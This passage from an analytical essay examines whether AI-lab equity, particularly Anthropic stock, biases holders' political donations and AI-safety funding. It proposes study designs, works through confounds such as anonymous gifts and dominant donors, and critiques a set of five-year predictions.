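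The same ambiguity would affect AI grants. A think tank that supports chip controls after receiving money from Anthropic staff may have changed its position because of the money, or may have received the money because it already supported the controls. Its comments would show how the think tank behaved, and only indirectly what the donors wanted.

### From companies to people

*Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites’ Campaign Contribution Behavior* (Teso, 2025) tracked personal campaign donations by 401,557 leaders of 14,807 American companies between 1999 and 2018. Donations rose by 11% when a politician joined a committee that mattered to the leader's company, mainly because of gifts to the committee's most powerful members. Kellogg Insight's *When Executives Donate to Politicians* describes the 11% as a rise in the likelihood of giving.

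Company interests affect executives' personal political donations, but may not explain much of them. Corporate leaders give more to politicians who matter to their companies than to other politicians, and Teso (2022), in *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, attributed only 13% of that difference to a search for influence. *Avenues of Influence*, a study of Fortune 500 directors and chief executives, found that they mostly donate in line with their personal ideology.

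The method of these studies applies to AI donors better than their numerical results do. The studies follow the same donor, whose basic views change slowly, as the donor's reason to seek influence changes. In Teso's data, that reason changed because of politicians' committee seats, which most donors don't control. Once legislators have written a bill, how it affects each firm rarely changes, so a study of AI donors needs to use changes in the donor's equity instead.

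AI-lab shareholders also differ from the executives in Teso's data. An executive is responsible for the company's interests, while an engineer with 0.001% of Anthropic has no such duty and gains very little from any one bill, so her response is probably smaller than 11%. The founders are more like the executives, but there are only seven of them.

### When shares turn into cash

Anthropic's staff could sell shares in the tender offer of early 2026, and public trading began on 19 November. The lock-up ends by mid-May 2027 for most holders and by mid-November for the founders and the largest investors, so for up to six months most employees will be able to sell while the founders cannot. If equity drives political giving, the employees' donations should start to shift away from efforts to regulate rivals during those months, while the founders' donations should not.

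Selling also gives people far more money to donate, which can hide the change. Suppose an engineer gives $10,000 a year before she sells, including $6,000 to rival-binding work and $2,000 to self-binding work. After selling, she gives $100,000, including $50,000 to rival-binding work and $30,000 to self-binding work. The rival-binding share of her giving has fallen from 60% to 50%, while the self-binding share has risen from 20% to 30%. But her rival-binding gifts have grown more than eightfold, so a researcher who looked only at dollars might conclude that selling had made her more hostile to competitors.

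The way a donor divides her giving can also mislead. The law caps gifts to a candidate but not to a super PAC, so a donor who becomes richer will send a larger share of her money to super PACs even if her opinions stay the same. The researcher should compare gifts to candidates only with other gifts to candidates, and grants only with other grants.

People who sell quickly may also have cared less about the company before selling, so it is safer to compare everyone who is allowed to sell with everyone who is not yet allowed to, whether or not they sell. This makes the measured effect smaller. If 40% of those allowed to sell do so and their preferences shift by 10 points, the group's average moves by only 4 points.

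News can change everyone's giving at the same time. A new chip scandal in June 2027 would probably increase support for export controls even among people with no shares, so the study also needs to follow donors without shares over the same months.

### Selection, secrecy and a few rich donors

Following the same person over time deals with much of the selection problem, because someone who joined Anthropic out of fear of China presumably still fears China after selling their shares. But it doesn't show how that person's views would have changed in another job. The staff of a start-up that a lab buys with its own shares would be a useful comparison, because they receive lab equity without having applied to work at the lab. People who turned down job offers from a lab would also help, but the lab would have to share its hiring records.

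Hidden gifts could distort the result more. Suppose that 20 of the 100 equity holders give only through anonymous channels. Of the other 80, whose gifts are visible, 48 fund rival-binding work and 16 fund self-binding work, the same percentages as before. The 20-point result would fall to −8 points if all 20 hidden donors funded only self-binding work, and rise to +32 if they all funded only rival-binding work.

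Nobody knows whether hidden gifts tend to support regulating rivals or regulating the donors' own firms. An Anthropic employee who pays for a campaign to pause AI has an obvious reason to stay anonymous, so the visible gifts may make staff look more self-interested than they are. Bertrand and colleagues could not trace companies' direct gifts or executives' large charitable grants, so they left them out. A study of lab equity needs to include individuals' grants, since most of the money will probably be given that way. Sponsors of donor-advised funds could help by publishing totals for each employer without naming anyone. A confidential survey could also produce such totals, although people who feel awkward about their giving may not answer.

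A few large donors can also skew the results. If 99 employees each give $10,000 to self-binding work and one founder gives $9 million to rival-binding work, about 90% of the money goes to rival-binding work, although 99% of the donors gave to self-binding work. The share of money matters for what gets funded, but the share of donors is better evidence of how equity affects people in general. Researchers should report both, then repeat the analysis without each of the largest donors in turn. If the result disappears when one donor is left out, it reflects that donor's giving and not a general pattern.

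### The five-year predictions

The writer in the effective altruism movement who worried in March 2026 about Anthropic's donors made three predictions for the next five years. If the concern was right:

1. money from Anthropic equity would exceed 40% of all funding for AI safety non-profits;
2. funding for groups that had recommended binding constraints on frontier AI would grow more slowly than average;
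3. METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluation groups aligned with Anthropic, unless METR found substantial government or other non-industry money.

The writer would accept being wrong if more than half of the groups' funding came from outside the industry and their findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

Putting numbers on the worry was useful, though the writer admitted that these were not clean tests. The 40% prediction measures how concentrated the funding is, not bias. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, and giving 1% of that to AI safety each year would supply more than $1 billion a year, so even unbiased donors could easily pass 40%. The writer also had no figure for the current share.

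The prediction about binding constraints is the most relevant, but chip controls are binding too. A group that campaigns only for tighter export controls could grow quickly on Anthropic money, and this would count as evidence against the writer's prediction even though the self-interest account predicts that growth. A test should therefore use the incidence scores. It should also count only money from lab-equity donors, because other foundations may step in to support the groups those donors avoid.

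The METR prediction is the weakest. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, so slow growth might reflect its own policy. If it grows quickly on government grants, the prediction's exception applies. METR is also only one organisation, so a single grant or a new director could change its budget.

The thresholds can also both be missed or both be met. If Anthropic equity supplied 35% of the money, other industry sources 20% and everyone else 45%, neither the 40% nor the 50% test would be met. Both would be met if Anthropic equity supplied 42% and non-industry sources 55%. The other half of the test, binding constraints on Anthropic, depends heavily on Congress and the states, which could pass or reject a law for reasons unrelated to donors.

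A better test would name the groups now and record their 2025 budgets. The prediction would be that donors with equity in an AI lab will give a smaller share of their policy money to work on regulating that lab than donors who had the same earlier beliefs but hold no equity.

### What would count against each account

| Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shareholders favour rules that burden rivals | Holders at different labs back the same rules even when their labs' interests conflict, and selling does not change what people fund |
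| Shareholders want no rules at all | Holders pay for costly self-binding rules more often than similar people without equity |
| Shareholders want rules that small firms cannot afford | Holders support exemptions for small developers, including ones that compete with their own lab |
| Beliefs about danger came first | People who held the same beliefs before joining drift apart according to which lab's shares they own, and how many |
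| Colleagues and workplace culture shape views, with or without shares | Staff paid only in cash keep their earlier views while colleagues with equity change theirs |

A result close to zero would count against the first account only if the study were large enough. With a standard error of 13 points, an estimate of zero is compatible with an effect of 25 points in either direction, larger than the effect in the worked example.
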